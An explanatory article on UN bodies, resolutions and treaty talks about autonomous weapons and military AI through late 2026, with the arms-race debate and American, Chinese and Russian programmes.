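# Military AI arms races under non-binding UN calls to halt development

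## The UN bodies involved and the kinds of military AI at issue

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work in armed forces that once needed human perception or judgment, such as picking out a vehicle in a drone's video or searching an enemy's network for a way in. Since 2014 governments have met in Geneva under the United Nations to discuss limits on one kind of military AI, weapons that select and attack targets on their own, but they have not agreed on a treaty. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had asked them to conclude a legally binding instrument (a treaty or protocol that binds the states that join it) by the end of 2026. On 21 November 2026 they agreed instead to two more years of work on a text whose legal status they left open, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

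These talks stem from concern about both the weapons themselves and an arms race, in which rival states build up weapons faster in response to each other. UN bodies and officials have issued non-binding calls, which create no legal duty. Many of these are calls for limits, and some are for a moratorium, a halt to development, testing or deployment for a set time or until rules exist.

### Which UN decisions bind states

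The Security Council is the only UN body that can bind all member states on matters of peace and security. Under Article 25 of the United Nations Charter, the organisation's founding treaty, members agree to carry out the Council's decisions. Except on procedural matters, a decision needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from its five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). Article 26 also makes the Council responsible for drawing up plans to regulate armaments. A binding order to stop some form of military AI is therefore legally conceivable, but the United States, Russia and China could each veto it, and they are among the states that would have to obey it.

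Council resolutions also mix orders with requests, and the verb usually shows which is which. "Decides" normally marks an obligation, while "urges" marks a request, even where the Council invokes Chapter VII, the part of the Charter that allows sanctions and military force. Security Council Report's *Security Council Action Under Chapter VII* (2008) gives an example from 2007, when the Council invoked that chapter but made only a non-binding request, urging the parties in Côte d'Ivoire to give information to its sanctions experts. Lawyers disagree about whether a Council decision outside Chapter VII is binding. On a strict reading, which The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Soft law* sets out, it creates no duty, but the International Court of Justice took the other view in a 1971 opinion on Namibia.

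A debate in the Council carries much less weight. On 24 November 2026, the Council debated conflict resolution and rapid technological change. The president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, argued there that no weapon should put hostilities beyond the limits of human control. Her speech, Spoljaric's *ICRC president* (2026), has moral authority but imposes no obligations.

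In the General Assembly, all 193 member states have one vote each and none has a veto, as Better World Campaign's *UN System, Explained* (2025) notes. But on disarmament, the Charter lets the Assembly only discuss and recommend. A recommendation on peace and security needs two thirds of the members present and voting, and neither a bigger majority nor stronger wording gives it more legal force. In December 2025 the Assembly "demanded" that humans keep control over the command systems of nuclear weapons, according to United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, but this was still a recommendation. Such texts can still matter politically. Reaching Critical Will argues in *UN General Assembly First Committee* that they can set standards of behaviour and prepare the ground for treaties.

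The Secretary-General can warn, propose and set target dates, as Guterres did for 2026, but cannot legislate for states. Groups of experts cannot do so either, and their reports become law only if governments write them into a treaty and then join it.

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, already applies to military AI. A force that uses an autonomous weapon must still distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). But states have no dedicated rule on which autonomous weapons they may never use, or on how much control a person must keep over the rest.

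### The First Committee, the Assembly and the CCW

Disarmament resolutions begin in the First Committee, one of the General Assembly's six main committees, where every member state has a seat. Each session has a general debate, then thematic discussions, then action on drafts. In 2025 the Committee put 49 of its 63 texts to a recorded vote. Approved drafts then go to the full Assembly. The 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons passed in the Committee on 5 November and in the Assembly on 2 December (Human Rights Watch, 2024). Because the same governments vote both times, the second result is usually predictable, and diplomats and campaigners often cite the Committee's vote before the Assembly votes.

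The treaty talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that is independent of the General Assembly. It has a framework of general provisions and five protocols with rules on subjects such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Any party may propose a further protocol, and Austria among others wants one for autonomous weapons. States join each protocol separately, so a new one would bind only the states that chose to accept it. In July 2023, when the CCW had 126 parties, 109 of them had joined the protocol on blinding lasers, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA).

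The parties meet every year and hold a larger review conference every five years. At the December 2016 review conference, they set up a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons, as the United Nations' *Final report* (2017) records. Elsewhere in the UN, such groups are panels that advise the Secretary-General, but this one is open to every party to the treaty, and its members speak for their governments. The Group drafts and recommends, and the parties decide. In September 2026, after thirty days of formal meetings over three years, it agreed on a set of elements for a possible instrument but did not settle whether the instrument should be binding. Its chair then handed the elements to the parties, as an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, shows. The parties met in November and gave the Group its present task,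 which is to develop the instrument within two years and recommend its legal form.

The Assembly can urge the CCW's parties to move faster, but it cannot instruct them. After the November meeting, the ICRC appealed to states to deliver on a call for negotiations that 163 of them had backed in the First Committee a month earlier. Many of those governments also belong to the CCW, but it decides by consensus, so a single state can block a text that would pass by majority vote in the First Committee.

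*Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations*, by the UN disarmament officials Ebo and Prizeman (2026), defines consensus as the absence of any formal objection. Governments that don't fully agree with a text can therefore let it through while stating reservations or distancing themselves from particular paragraphs. But a single government can block the text by objecting. Ebo and Prizeman add that others who share its view can stay silent and let it object for them, which makes opposition look more isolated than it is. A list of the states that objected in public is therefore a poor guide to how many were content with the outcome.

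The consensus rule applies to procedure as well as substance. In November 2024 Russia refused to confirm the rules of procedure for the annual CCW meeting unless the parties restricted the role of observers, and the meeting went ahead only informally, according to Varella's *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (2024). Two years later the review conference lost several of its formal sessions because of Russian objections over procedure, The News International reported in *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The need for consensus also weakens the texts that do get through. Austria's delegate complained in September 2026 that a few delegations had made fundamental changes to the Group's text at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. The argument for the rule is that it keeps militarily significant states in the talks, including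 those that see no need for new law. Ebo and Prizeman accept this argument but also say that the rule has made substantive progress difficult.

### Four military uses of AI

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The person who switches it on may not know which target it will strike, or when and where. The Phalanx gun on US Navy ships, a long-standing example, can detect, track and fire on incoming missiles without waiting for an order when in automatic mode. As Phalanx shows, such a weapon need not depend on modern AI. A drone whose pilot picks the target by remote control is not autonomous, however advanced its software. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) lists tanks, submarines and missile defences among the other forms. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns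 for a treaty, accepts that some of these weapons have existed for years within narrow limits on their targets, area and operating time, but is concerned that AI is removing those limits.

It is hard to establish from outside how widely weapons already strike independently, because public information often does not reveal what part a person played in a given attack. *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports that activists say armed drones able to do so have appeared in some conflict zones, though not on a wide scale.

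Software that recommends targets or plans leaves the attack to people. The US military's Maven Smart System, for instance, combines satellite images and other intelligence on a screen and proposes targets for officers to review. Because a person must still act, such a system falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapon. But that person may not exercise human control, in the sense of real judgment over the decision to use force. An officer can test a recommendation given an hour and independent intelligence, but probably not in twenty seconds with a long queue waiting. States disagree on how much human control requires, and Russia told the CCW meeting in September 2026 that each state should decide for itself what form human control should take.

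Nuclear command and control is the chain of sensors, communications and procedures through which leaders learn of an attack and order or withhold a nuclear strike. AI could be used in this chain well before the launch decision. Software might, for example, sort satellite and radar signals and estimate whether a missile attack has begun. A person would still decide whether to retaliate, but would have only minutes to do so, based on that estimate. The CCW deals with conventional weapons, so the General Assembly has taken up this use instead, and it adopted a separate resolution on it in 2025.

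Offensive cyber tools attack through computer networks. An AI model might search the software of an enemy's air-defence radar for an unknown flaw and write the code that shuts the radar down before an air raid. The UN has also had a separate forum for this area, a General Assembly working group on the security of information and communications technologies, which met from 2021 to 2025 and adopted its reports by consensus.

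The same general-purpose model, trained on a broad mass of text, images and computer code instead of for one task, can serve all these uses. A model that can describe a photograph for a civilian user can also describe a column of vehicles for a targeting officer, and one that can find a programming error for an engineer to repair can find the same error for an attacker. It can also summarise warning reports or draft a plan of operations without being modified. Its role in a military system depends on which data it receives, what its output controls and whether a person has to approve the result. If an armed force removes the approval step from a targeting program and connects the output to a weapon, it has an autonomous weapon system.

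Rules that name a type of weapon do not cover the AI model inside it, and regulating the model itself would also affect its civilian users.

### From research to use

A call to "stop" a military technology can refer to its research, development, testing, deployment or use. For a drone that hunts tanks without a pilot, research establishes whether software can recognise a camouflaged tank from the air. In development, engineers build that software into a particular drone with a particular warhead. Testing means flying the drone against targets on a range to learn how often it hits the wrong thing. Deployment gives military units finished drones that are ready to launch. Use begins when a commander sends one against an enemy.

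Existing treaties restrict different stages of this sequence. The CCW protocol on blinding lasers, which states adopted in 1995 before anyone had used such a weapon, prohibits use and transfer but still allows parties to research, build and store them. The protocol on incendiary weapons is narrower and only restricts how forces use them. The mine-ban convention prohibits production and stockpiling as well as use and transfer. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 covers only test explosions and does not limit existing arsenals.

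Proposals on autonomous weapons vary in the same way. The ICRC wants states to prohibit unpredictable systems and those that directly target humans, and to restrict the development and use of the others. The elements that the Group of Governmental Experts agreed in September 2026 include measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life cycle. These measures require care at those stages but do not halt any of them.

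A state that halts one stage can continue with the others. If rivals agree only to refrain from use, each may still complete its research, then test and stockpile its drones, so all of them would be ready if war broke out. A halt to deployment still allows testing. With software, the last steps can also be very short. If a drone already in service requires its operator to confirm every strike, an update that removes this requirement may be enough to make it an autonomous weapon. A halt to military research would come early enough to prevent this, but it would not cover civilian companies whose general-purpose models armed forces can adapt.

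## What the UN texts on military AI ask states to do

UN bodies and officials have asked states for five things, from most to least demanding: a halt to work on certain weapons, a prohibition of some weapons, human control, treaty negotiations and further discussion. Individual experts and officials have made the two strongest requests, while governments voting in the General Assembly have asked for less.

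### Calls to halt or prohibit autonomous weapons

The clearest request for a halt came in 2013 from Christof Heyns, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, an independent expert who reports to the Human Rights Council. In his report that year, he recommended that every state declare a national moratorium on what he called lethal autonomous robotics. The moratorium would cover at least their testing, production, transfer, acquisition, deployment and use, and would last until states agreed on an international framework.

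Heyns's list omitted research and development, although the words "at least" left governments free to go further. A state could have followed his advice and still paid engineers to write targeting software, as long as nobody tested it in a weapon. Each government could also declare or end its own moratorium without agreement from its rivals. The Council did not turn the recommendation into a resolution, and governments took the subject to the CCW instead.

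Ten years after Heyns's report, the main request was for a treaty. On 5 October 2023, Computer Weekly reported, Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the ICRC, jointly urged governments to start negotiating a legally binding instrument and to finish by 2026. They wanted to prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict others. A restricted weapon would stay legal if the force using it met conditions such as limits on where and for how long the weapon operates. Guterres and Spoljaric did not ask anyone to stop developing or deploying autonomous weapons during the talks.

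Guterres asked states for less as his treaty deadline approached, even as his language grew stronger. In late August 2026 he warned that the world was dangerously close to crossing a moral red line, the autonomous targeting of people by machines, and Spoljaric called such targeting morally repugnant, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). He had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026, but on 16 November he asked governments only to "move towards negotiating" one, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026).

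Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, has come closer to Heyns's position. Three days before Guterres's message, he argued that states have to limit the spread of lethal weapons to protect their populations' right to life. He said the most effective way would be to prohibit the development or deployment of autonomous weapons designed or used to target human beings (Common Dreams' *UN Secretary-General Urges Global Mechanism to Address Threat of 'Killer Robots'*). Unlike Heyns, Türk named development, but only for weapons aimed at people. His prohibition would not cover a system that attacks incoming missiles or radar stations. Whether it covered a drone might depend on whether the drone's software is designed to detect soldiers or tanks. His actual call to states was to begin negotiations.

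### Human control over nuclear weapons

In December 2025 the Assembly used its most forceful verb when it demanded that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command and control systems until states have eliminated nuclear weapons. According to the United Nations account of the vote, the demand expressly includes systems "that integrate artificial intelligence technology". The Assembly therefore did not ask nuclear powers to keep AI out of these systems. An air force could use AI software to sort radar signals and still meet the demand, as long as people kept control of the system. The Assembly also put the subject on the agenda of its next session, according to the text reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026).

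The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, which is weak support for a text of this kind. Of the nine nuclear-armed states, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against it, while China, India and Pakistan did not. France, the United Kingdom and the United States had declared in 2022 that people would stay in control of decisions to use their nuclear weapons, so voting against the resolution did not necessarily mean opposing human control.

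A year later, on 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons warned that AI in command and early-warning systems could raise nuclear risks. They also called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. All nine had boycotted the conference, according to The Straits Times' *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*.

### The Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons

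An Assembly resolution opens with a preamble that recalls earlier decisions and expresses concerns, followed by requests in numbered operative paragraphs that each begin with a verb. In its first resolution on autonomous weapons, in December 2023, the Assembly "stresses" the urgent need to address the problems they raise and "requests" a report from the Secretary-General. The main task fell to him, and states only had to send him their views. He received 58 submissions from more than 73 countries, some writing jointly, and another 33 from the ICRC and civil society groups, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024).

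In 2024 the Assembly decided to hold informal consultations in New York the following year. The Arms Control Association's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* reports that many governments had told Guterres they were frustrated with the lack of progress in the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts. The consultations were open to every UN member, including states outside the CCW, and to companies, scientists and campaigners. Governments could also raise matters that had received little attention in Geneva, such as human rights law and the spread of these weapons to armed groups. The resolution did not mandate treaty talks, which Human Rights Watch attributes to vigorous opposition from a few states, notably the United States.

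The UN General Assembly's 2025 resolution, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, uses the verbs "underlines", "encourages", "stresses" and "calls upon", and it "decides" only to put the item on the next year's agenda. Most specifically, it calls upon the CCW's parties "to work towards completing" the elements of an instrument, "with a view to future negotiations". This wording is cautious, since a government could comply by taking part in drafting without ever agreeing to negotiate.

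The Assembly comes closest to a prohibition in the preamble, where it reaffirms that nobody may use a weapon that cannot comply with international humanitarian law. This restates existing law and covers the use of weapons, not their development. The Assembly also expresses concern there about an emerging arms race and recognises that new technologies could, in some circumstances, help to protect civilians. It takes note of the Secretary-General's calls for a treaty but does not call for one itself.

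On 29 October 2026 the First Committee went further and called for negotiations, approving the text by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*. A year earlier it had approved a softer version by 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions (Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 2025). The stronger text gained seven votes in favour, and the number against did not change. Much of the gain may be due to higher attendance, because 177 delegations voted in 2026 and 169 in 2025.

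China, Iran and Saudi Arabia abstained in 2026. The Chinese government says it favours a legally binding instrument "when conditions have matured". Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations, quoted in Excélsior, considers this a calculated ambiguity. The wording lets China support a treaty in principle without accepting a date for one.

The table orders the Assembly's texts by how much they request, beginning with the most demanding.

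| Subject and date | Main request | For, against, abstaining | Votes against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear command, December 2025 | Keep human control | 118, 9, 44 | Argentina, Burundi, Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United Kingdom, United States |
| Autonomous weapons, October 2026 (First Committee) | Negotiate rules | 163, 5, 9 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
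| Autonomous weapons, December 2025 | Work towards completing the elements of an instrument | 164, 6, 7 | Six states, including Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States |
| Autonomous weapons, December 2024 | Hold consultations | 166, 3, 15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| Autonomous weapons, December 2023 | Send views for a report | 152, 4, 11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia |
| Military AI in general, December 2025 | Hold informal exchanges | 167, 5, 5 | Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

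The last resolution in the table covers all military uses of AI, but the Assembly asked for little in it. According to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, the Assembly decided to convene a three-day meeting in Geneva, where governments would discuss a report by the Secretary-General, and to have officials write a factual summary. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) describes this resolution and the one on nuclear command as calls for greater international scrutiny of the risks. Most governments accepted the mild wording, but the United States and Russia, whose opposition matters most, voted against the resolution. The American position on autonomous weapons has also hardened, as the United States did not vote against the resolutions on them in 2023 or 2024.

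The 163 votes of October 2026 were cast in the Committee, although some newspapers reported them as a decision of the full Assembly. The Assembly was voting on the Committee's texts by 3 December. That day it adopted Japan's annual resolution on abolishing nuclear weapons by 148 votes to 6, with 23 abstentions (Jiji Press, *U.N. Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution*, 2026). The Committee had approved the same text in October by 150 to 7, with 25 abstentions (Jiji Press, *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution*, 2026). The Assembly also adopted an Algerian text on security in the Mediterranean (Echorouk Online, *UN General Assembly Overwhelmingly Adopts Algeria’s Mediterranean Security Resolution*). Press coverage up to 5 December reported no Assembly result for the 2026 texts on AI.

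### No Assembly resolution asks for a halt to development

The UN General Assembly did not ask states to stop developing anything in any of the resolutions on military AI that it adopted from 2023 to 2025. The official record does not support the claim, made on some undated web pages, that there is a UN "moratorium resolution" on military AI. The Assembly publishes a list of the drafts that the First Committee recommends to it each year, and the three in the table are the only 2025 drafts specifically on military AI. The October 2026 draft called for negotiations.

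The General Assembly has sometimes asked states to halt an activity. In 1993 it called for a moratorium on exports of anti-personnel mines, and in 2022 it called on states to commit to ending destructive missile tests against satellites. The sponsors of the military AI texts, by contrast, have sought language that most governments would accept.

A halt and regulation would affect the same weapon differently. Suppose a company is developing a drone that finds and attacks armoured vehicles by itself. Under a moratorium like the one Heyns proposed, the company could not test the drone, and the army could not buy it, until an international framework existed. Under the approach that Guterres and the ICRC favour, the company could test the drone and the army could buy it while diplomats negotiated. The eventual treaty might then let the army keep using the drone on certain conditions, for example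 that it operates only in areas without civilians and that an operator can call it off.

How much a prohibition would restrict armed forces also depends on where states draw the line. Germany and France advocate a two-tier approach that would ban fully autonomous systems entirely beyond human control and regulate weapons with autonomous functions, according to a German foreign ministry statement reproduced in HeadTopics' *Verhandlungen über Killer-Roboter*. Few commanders are likely to want a weapon that nobody can control, so such a narrow ban would probably stop few existing programmes. The ICRC's proposed ban on all autonomous weapons that target people would be much broader, because it would apply even if a commander chose the area and could cancel the attack.

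Journalists often miss these distinctions. HeadTopics reported in a headline that 163 states want a ban, when those states had voted for negotiations. Jaff (2026) claims in a headline in *UN einigen sich auf Definition von »Killerrobotern«* that nobody wants a ban. Governments in Geneva are discussing red lines for particular systems rather than a ban on all autonomous weapons, but the ICRC and Türk want to ban a large class of them.

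### The experts' text of September 2026

On 5 September 2026, the Group of Governmental Experts adopted the elements of a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. Its November 2023 mandate was to "consider and formulate" such elements by consensus, without prejudging the instrument's nature (Human Rights Watch, 2024). The Netherlands chaired the talks, and its foreign minister announced that 128 states had reached agreement. Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described the result as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty.

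The Group's text includes a description of the weapons concerned. Until then, the parties had argued for years over which weapons they were discussing. In InfoCom's Greek version, a lethal autonomous weapon system consists of one or more weapons that can, working together, identify, select and engage a target with force without human intervention. The phrase "one or more" covers groups of drones that divide the work, such as when one drone finds a vehicle and another destroys it.

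The experts also affirmed that complying with international humanitarian law requires human control and judgment, and they included restrictions on systems that cannot comply. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) counts these among the positive elements of a text it otherwise considers significantly watered down, and says that Russia, the United States and other states insisted on changes to widely supported provisions.

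Some of the cuts affect whether the text could restrain development. Negotiators removed references to design and development, according to Human Rights Watch, though measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life cycle remain. They also took out predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, which engineers have to build into a weapon before anyone deploys it. Traceability, for instance, depends on the weapon recording the data that led it to a target, and a commander cannot add those records after an attack. Without such requirements, the text puts more of the burden on the people who use the weapon.

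A further change narrowed the scope from international law to international humanitarian law. The Assembly had affirmed in 2025 that human rights law also applies to autonomous weapons. Human rights law governs how police may use force in peacetime, when humanitarian law does not apply. Campaigners complain that governments have paid too little attention to the use of these weapons against a state's own population, HeadTopics reports. The text also leaves out AI that selects targets for people to attack, which the Israeli army has used in Gaza, so the talks do not cover one of the most common military uses of AI.

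By the end of the session, 76 states supported starting treaty negotiations. Seventy of them were parties to the CCW. That is a majority of its parties, but not enough to start negotiations there, because the CCW decides by consensus.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

Governments stated their positions before the conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. In early September, Brazil, speaking for 47 states, and Algeria, speaking for the African countries, called for binding rules. On 22 October, a group of 50 countries including France described human control over the use of force as urgent. Earlier in October, the United States had proposed that governments spend five years on a non-binding instrument, while the ICRC and campaigners wanted the work done in one year, according to Excélsior.

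Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) then proposed that the conference launch negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. The Los Angeles Times reports that this effort failed. Around 100 countries agreed that regulation was needed, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed it, according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026). All three want to stay free to develop these weapons.

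Much of the dispute was over the word "negotiate". According to the Swiss broadcaster RTS, the conference's president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, said that some delegations objected to the word and that the parties agreed on a replacement. Al-Ahed News' *Countries Agree to Develop Int’l Framework on Autonomous Weapons*, which relays the RTS account in English, gives the replacement as "develop", while other reports give it as "elaborate".

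A mandate to negotiate a legally binding instrument would have committed the parties to aim for a treaty. Under the mandate they adopted, which is to elaborate a text, a state that rejects binding rules can help write the text and then argue that it should be a political declaration. The daily work may still look much like negotiation, since delegates will argue over each paragraph. Governments will decide the text's legal form when the experts' two years are over.

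Both sides compromised on timing. The United States had wanted five years, and Thöni singled out the shorter period as an achievement. But supporters of a treaty cannot be sure that all their allies will insist on one. Germany told the news site heise online that it was ready to negotiate a binding protocol but did not rule out supporting a different mandate that could win consensus, HeadTopics reports. That might mean accepting non-binding rules.

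Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that others might view it less favorably. She said a binding instrument was still possible (Anews), and urged governments to start work the following Monday and make it as strong as possible. She mainly regretted that the conference had not reviewed how states were carrying out the existing protocols, on weapons such as mines and incendiaries, at a time of growing conflict. Russia had been fighting over procedure to keep the European Union from denouncing the war in Ukraine at the meeting.

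The ICRC said the parties had missed an opportunity by failing to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a treaty. Campaigners were harsher. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 300 organisations, complained of a "watered-down mandate", and its director, Nicole van Rooijen, said delay puts civilians at risk because armed forces already use such technology. Beatrice Fihn, founder of the advocacy group Lex International, said governments were putting the problem off for two more years. Max Tegmark, a machine-learning researcher who founded the Future of Life Institute, accused states of deciding that more talks were enough.

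These readings differ mainly in what they compare the outcome with. Nakamitsu and Thöni can fairly call it progress, because the 2023 mandate was to formulate elements of an instrument and the new one is to produce the instrument itself. It is a failure compared with the treaty that Guterres and Spoljaric wanted by 2026, and Nakamitsu acknowledged that the Secretary-General had sought much more. The campaigners have a stronger case about what happens next. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch objected that the agreement sets out no clear process for adopting new rules, according to Al-Ahed News. If the experts recommend a protocol in 2028, the CCW's parties must still adopt it by consensus, and under the convention it would take effect six months after the twentieth state accepted it. The process is therefore unlikely to bind any state before 2029, even on the most favourable timetable.

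## Why states keep developing military AI

Diplomats in Geneva are working on a text that will probably not bind any state before 2029, and the governments with the strongest armed forces are developing military AI without waiting for it. In speeches, interviews and statements to UN committees, most of their officials explain this by pointing to what a rival is doing or might do. Political scientists have two established concepts for this situation, the arms race and the security dilemma.

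### Arms races and the security dilemma

Two countries are in an arms race when each builds up its weapons faster than it otherwise would because the other is building up. Britain and Germany did this before the First World War, when each planned its battleships by counting the other's. An army that buys drones because they cost less than tanks is not in an arms race, even if its neighbour is buying drones too.

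The security dilemma explains how an arms race can begin between governments that only want to be safe. The American political scientist Robert Jervis gave the standard account in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). When a state arms to protect itself, its neighbours cannot be sure that it will never use the weapons against them, so they arm too. The first state then faces stronger neighbours and may be no safer than before.

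Jervis thought the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attack is easier than defence and whether states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. A fortress worries neighbouring states very little because it cannot be used to invade them. The dilemma is worst when attack has the advantage and the two kinds of weapon look alike.

Offensive and defensive uses of military AI are hard to tell apart. The software that lets a gun recognise an incoming drone is close to the software that lets a drone recognise a tank, and a foreign observer can see neither. It is less clear whether AI favours attack. In Ukraine, small drones inflict heavy losses on either army when it advances, which helps the defender on the ground. But cheap long-range drones also let a weaker state hit airfields and factories far behind the front.

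The security dilemma also assumes that nobody is planning an attack. Ukraine is arming because Russia invaded it, not because of a misunderstanding that better information could clear up. The dilemma fits the United States and China better, since they are not at war and each accuses the other of seeking dominance.

### Whether military AI is an arms race

Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who helped write its policy on autonomous weapons, argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that "arms race" is the wrong description. Military spending on AI was then a very small part of defence budgets, nothing like the surge in shipbuilding before 1914. He also compared AI to electricity. Armed forces adopt AI for hundreds of tasks, many of them dull, and nobody can count it the way navies once counted battleships.

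Scharre worried that competition would lead commanders to hand decisions to machines to keep up with faster opponents, and that governments that believed they were in a race would cut corners on testing. In his view, calling the competition a race is itself harmful because it gives officials a reason to field weapons they would otherwise have kept in testing.

His point about money looks weaker now. The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal year 2026, the first to list autonomy separately, included $13.4 billion for it, or about 1.4% of the total. For 2027, the Pentagon requested about $54 billion for a single office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which had received roughly $226 million the year before. Most of that request depended on Congress passing a separate spending bill, but an increase on that scale would be hard to call normal growth.

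Defence budgets also show little of the cost of the most important component, the general-purpose models that armed forces use, because private companies pay to train them. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official* reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital intelligence officer, said in September 2026 that up to two million people a week were using GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial AI models. Before the platform opened, perhaps 80,000 people in the department used AI. Stanley listed uses including contracting, logistics, intelligence and warfighting. This range supports Scharre's comparison with electricity, even though use has grown so fast.

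The most visible American plan is the Autonomous Warfare Command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026. Led by a four-star officer, it would build and supply autonomous and robotic systems for all the services. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* notes that the United States last created a command of this rank in 2019, for space. The new command does not exist yet. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon plans Autonomous Warfare Command, needs Congress* gives a target date of 1 October 2027 and reports that both houses of Congress still have to approve it.

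A combatant command normally directs forces that the army, navy and other services have recruited and equipped. Hegseth wants the Autonomous Warfare Command to have "service-like authorities", which would also give it a say over people, money and purchasing. Myers and Tucker (2026) report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each service would also set up its own component command. Until then, Project Agincourt will pair soldiers with entrepreneurs and move spending decisions closer to front-line units. New military specialties would give people careers in autonomy, and a later government would find these changes harder to undo than a research contract.

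Hegseth also announced Project Meridian, a study of future warfare with a report due on 28 January 2027. According to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*, Elon Musk, the drone manufacturer Palmer Luckey and the former House speaker Newt Gingrich lead the study. Earlier in September, Musk had backed calls to slow the development of advanced AI.

China's plans for military AI date back to at least 2019 and are hard to measure. In that year's defence white paper, *China's National Defense in the New Era*, the government wrote that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". In 2022, Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's congress that China would speed up development of "unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities". Officers of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) use "intelligentised" warfare to mean fighting in which AI helps with everything from sensing and planning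 to controlling weapons.

*Battlefield Singularity* (2017), a report by Elsa Kania, an American specialist on China's People's Liberation Army (PLA), describes a 2016 article by Chen Hanghui of the army's command college. Chen expected combat to become too fast for the human brain, so that commanders would have to leave most decisions to machines. The article is not doctrine, and other Chinese officers have worried about losing control. Kania also found that PLA writers followed American projects closely and treated them as something China had to match. China publishes no figure for its spending on military AI, so outsiders can't say how quickly it is growing.

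The evidence that one side is reacting to the other is weaker for the United States. Trump and Stanley talk about beating China, but Hegseth justified the new command mainly with the war in Ukraine, cheap computing and the high price of conventional weapons. The United States might want cheap drones for those reasons even if China had none.

Russia and Ukraine fit the definition best. Ukraine made its drone units a separate branch of the armed forces in 2024, and Russia followed in 2025. When one side jams the radio link between a drone and its pilot, the other adds software that can steer the drone through the last few hundred metres without a pilot. Between the United States and China, "arms race" fairly describes how officials talk and, since 2026, how the Pentagon wants to spend, but it is not yet established that each country's weapons programmes respond to the other's in this way.

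### The American argument for staying ahead

The UN Security Council met on 23 September 2026 to discuss AI and international security. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the council that rapid progress in AI was "not a reason to pause its further development" and did not justify new international bodies to control it, A News reports. He recommended that each country make its own laws, and he accepted talks at the UN as long as they did not "drift towards global governance".

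Kratsios was speaking about advanced AI in general, which Trump had renamed "superintelligence" the day before, not about weapons in particular. The United States addressed military AI more directly when it explained its vote against the 2025 resolution on the subject. According to Klare, the delegation objected that the resolution, which only arranged informal talks, could lead to "centralized control over a critical technology". The United States had supported a similar text a year earlier, so the change of government explains the vote better than the resolution's wording does.

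The objection to control stems from a belief that China would benefit from American restrictions, as Trump has argued. He told the General Assembly on 22 September that the United States led China "by a lot" and that whoever won in this technology would win altogether, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. Stanley made the military version of this argument the next day, when he said that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach".

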